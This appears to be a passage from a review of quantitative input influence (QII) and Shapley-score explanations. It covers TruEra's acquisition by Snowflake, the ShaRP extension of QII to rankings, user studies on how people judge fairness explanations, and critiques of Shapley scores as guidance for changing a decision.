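Snowflake, a company that stores and processes other firms' data, agreed to buy TruEra's platform in May 2024. Snowflake said TruEra's three founders were among the staff who were to join the company. The emphasis has since moved to applications that use large language models. Snowflake put TruEra's technology into a tool that evaluates these applications on more than 20 measures, including relevance and speed. It also kept TruLens, TruEra's library for developers of these applications, open source.

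Snowflake customers can still obtain Shapley scores for ordinary predictive models, but Snowflake's *Model Explainability* says the scores are computed with the SHAP library and does not mention QII. An analyst can supply up to 1,000 rows of comparison data. If 1,000 rows are sampled at random and the model's output lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error in any one score is at most about 0.09 with at least 95% probability. For some models based on decision trees, the analyst can omit the comparison data, but the scores may then not measure the same thing as QII.

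### Extending QII to rankings

In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) adapted QII to rankings, such as a list of college applicants in order of merit. They also released an implementation of the original QII framework, so researchers can compute the scores without TruEra's product.

Rankings need different quantities of interest because each person's result depends on everyone else's. In ShaRP's example, an applicant named Dia is third with a total of 4.4. If her essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her total rises to 4.6, but she stays third behind two applicants who also have 4.6. A method that explains totals would count the better essay as an improvement, even though her rank is the same. ShaRP can therefore measure influence on the rank itself, or on whether someone is among the top *k*, as well as on the total. For ranks, it reverses the subtraction so that a positive score still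 means a better result, since first place has the lowest number.

The choice of quantity can change the sign of a score. Pliatsika and colleagues examined a ranking of 189 US computer science departments, based on how much their staff publish in four areas. For Texas A&M University, publications in theory had a negative influence on the total but a slightly positive influence on the rank. Interdisciplinary research was the most important area for the total, and systems research was the most important for the rank. A department head who saw only one of these charts could draw the wrong conclusion about the other quantity.

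ShaRP also explains why one item ranks above another, by using each of the two as the source of replacement values for the other. This is close to the constant intervention in the 2016 paper. QII as defined in 2016 already draws replacement values jointly, although the published version of the ShaRP paper (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a difference between the two methods. What ShaRP actually adds is the new quantities and the method for pairs. The 2025 version also includes a usability study in which the explanations helped people make sense of the department ranking, which is a looser goal than predicting what would happen if a department published more.

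### How people judge signed explanations

*‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, a 2018 conference paper by Reuben Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues at Oxford and University College London, describes experiments on how people who were not data scientists reacted to explanations. Participants judged fictional automated decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, denying a promotion or freezing a bank account. Every decision went against the person concerned.

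The researchers wrote explanations in four styles. One of the fictional people, Sarah, is a 35-year-old driver who has not qualified for the cheapest car insurance. She drives 800 miles a month, 20% of them at night.

| Style | What Sarah learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Plus and minus signs for each factor: three minuses for age and for driving experience, one minus for keeping to speed limits, two pluses for night trips, one plus for mileage |
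| Sensitivity | She would have qualified with at most 10% of her driving at night, or with at most 700 miles a month |
| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident in the following year |
| Demographic | The share of drivers of her sex, age group and so on who qualified |

Binns and colleagues cite QII as a model for the first style, and the list resembles a personal transparency report. Its entries are signed, so it has little in common with Average QII. But the researchers made up the signs and had no classifier from which to compute them. The experiments therefore test a way of presenting scores, not whether QII's scores are accurate.

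The list is also easy to misread. A plus is bad for Sarah because it means a higher predicted chance of an accident. Night trips have more pluses than mileage, but only the sensitivity style shows how much she would have to reduce either.

In the first study, 19 people thought aloud about 15 cases each in a laboratory. Some objected to automated decisions in themselves, and the paper's title comes from one of their complaints. Others looked for the reasoning behind the numbers and did not find it. One participant accepted that existing debts were relevant to a loan but found a score of minus 7 for them "kinda out of proportion". The participant could not check that impression from the score alone, because doing so requires knowing the scale and the comparison group.

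The second study took place online with 325 people, divided into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". The style made little difference. It affected ratings of whether the factors were appropriate, but it affected ratings of whether the process was fair only for loans, where the result just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046). Because the study tested several statements and scenarios, one result this close to the threshold could easily be due to chance.

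In the third study, another 65 people each saw all four styles applied to the same applicant, as if four lenders or insurers had turned that person down. This time the style affected judgments in both settings. Participants rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity-based ones, and sometimes less fair than the other two styles. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see only one style get used to it and focus on the facts of the case. Most real applicants would see only one style, although someone who applies to several lenders might compare their explanations.

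In the online data, people who thought the process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved, with a correlation of 0.69. A review of 45 earlier studies of decisions in organisations and institutions found a correlation of 0.48 between the same two judgments. People seem to apply familiar ideas of justice to computers, although some participants doubted that a machine could be fair or unfair.

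### Perceived fairness and correct understanding

One of the statements in these experiments was "I understand the process by which the decision was made". Agreement with it had a correlation of 0.40 with perceived fairness, but it measures how confident people are that they understand, and they can be mistaken. Binns and colleagues could not have checked the answers, because there was no classifier and so no process to understand. They acknowledged this and warned that an explanation might make a decision seem more just by exploiting cognitive biases.

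Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, replaced the fictional explanations with ones they generated from a real model, which used race among its inputs to predict whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. More than 160 online workers judged the model's fairness. Some saw a version trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment lowered the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. The researchers also identified 23 cases in which changing the defendant's race reversed the unadjusted model's prediction.

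This design gives participants something real to detect. Some explanation styles were better at exposing bias in the model as a whole, and others unfair treatment in a particular case. People's existing views on algorithms and on the use of race also affected their judgments. But the study still measured judgments of fairness, and its influence explanations described the whole model, unlike a personal transparency report.

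Studies of professional users are less encouraging. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 critique by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, collects several. Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including SHAP. Many misunderstood what the scores represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Since KernelSHAP and the Shapley version of QII can produce identical numbers, there is little reason to expect readers of QII reports to do better.

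Passi and Jackson observed a company's data science team and saw managers declare a model useful because its top-ranked features matched their business intuition. Readers could react the same way to the mortgage model of Bracke and colleagues, who report that it agrees with earlier economic research.

### Whether Shapley scores answer people's questions

Kumar and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in the scores as well as in their readers. They consider Shapley scores poorly suited to three purposes of explanation drawn from legal scholarship: respecting the person affected, showing how to get a different result, and providing a basis for judging whether the model's rules are acceptable.

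Their argument about the first purpose draws on research into everyday explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley scores answer a question of this form, but they compare the outcome with the model's average output, which may never occur. For example, a bank either approves or refuses each loan, so no applicant receives the average decision of 0.67.

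People also select causes instead of dividing credit among them. Say a beetle grows long wings only in certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, the temperature is the natural explanation for its long wings, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with splitting the outcome among the three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest, because Shapley scores still make the necessary cause stand out. When the beetle is compared with one that had neither mutation and grew outside those temperatures, the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation scores 1/6.

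An analyst can deal with the problem of the average by choosing a more sensible comparison, as Merrick and Taly recommend and as QII's constant intervention allows. The reader then needs to know which comparison the analyst chose. At a bank that approves 90% of applications, a refused applicant's scores add up to −0.9 when compared with all applicants, −1 when compared with approved applicants and 0 when compared with other refused applicants. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues in its Policy Letter 114 on credit that different methods or comparison data can produce materially different reasons for the same decision, and that the people who receive the reasons rarely see which method or data was used.

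Kumar and colleagues see a further danger in using made-up records to judge a model. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. QII also relies on artificial records, and a lender that wanted to mislead an auditor could try the same trick. Defending QII on the grounds that independent replacement correctly describes the classifier does not help here, because the lender would have manipulated the classifier's behaviour on those records.

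Another of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley score, whatever its value. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. Yet raising the second input by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1. Equal scores are a defensible way to divide credit, since replacing either input with a random value brings the expected output to zero, but they don't help someone decide which input to change.

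The most serious part of the critique for QII is that a score does not show how changing an input would change the output, given that Datta and colleagues hoped to provide "guidance on how to reverse" a decision. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with *x* = 1 has an output of 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is 2. Although the score is positive and the person's value is above average, raising *x* further would lower the output, as would any other change to *x*, because 2 is the model's maximum.

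Comparing a refused applicant with an accepted one does not solve this. In the earlier comparison of two people who differed in both age and income, the refused person's Shapley scores were −0.5 for each feature, as if changing either one would get the person halfway to acceptance. The unary scores of zero and the set score of −1 correctly show that changing one feature alone has no effect, while changing both reverses the refusal. The QII family of measures can therefore meet the objection better than the Shapley scores in a personal transparency report.

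Kumar and colleagues point to methods that search directly for a change that would reverse the decision, preferably one the person can make. Cickovic and Serafino likewise suggest examining how a model responds to "what if" changes in its inputs. Some participants in the Oxford laboratory also wanted this kind of information. One approved of a loan refusal because it came with an explanation that another £2,000 of income, or a smaller loan, would have led to acceptance.
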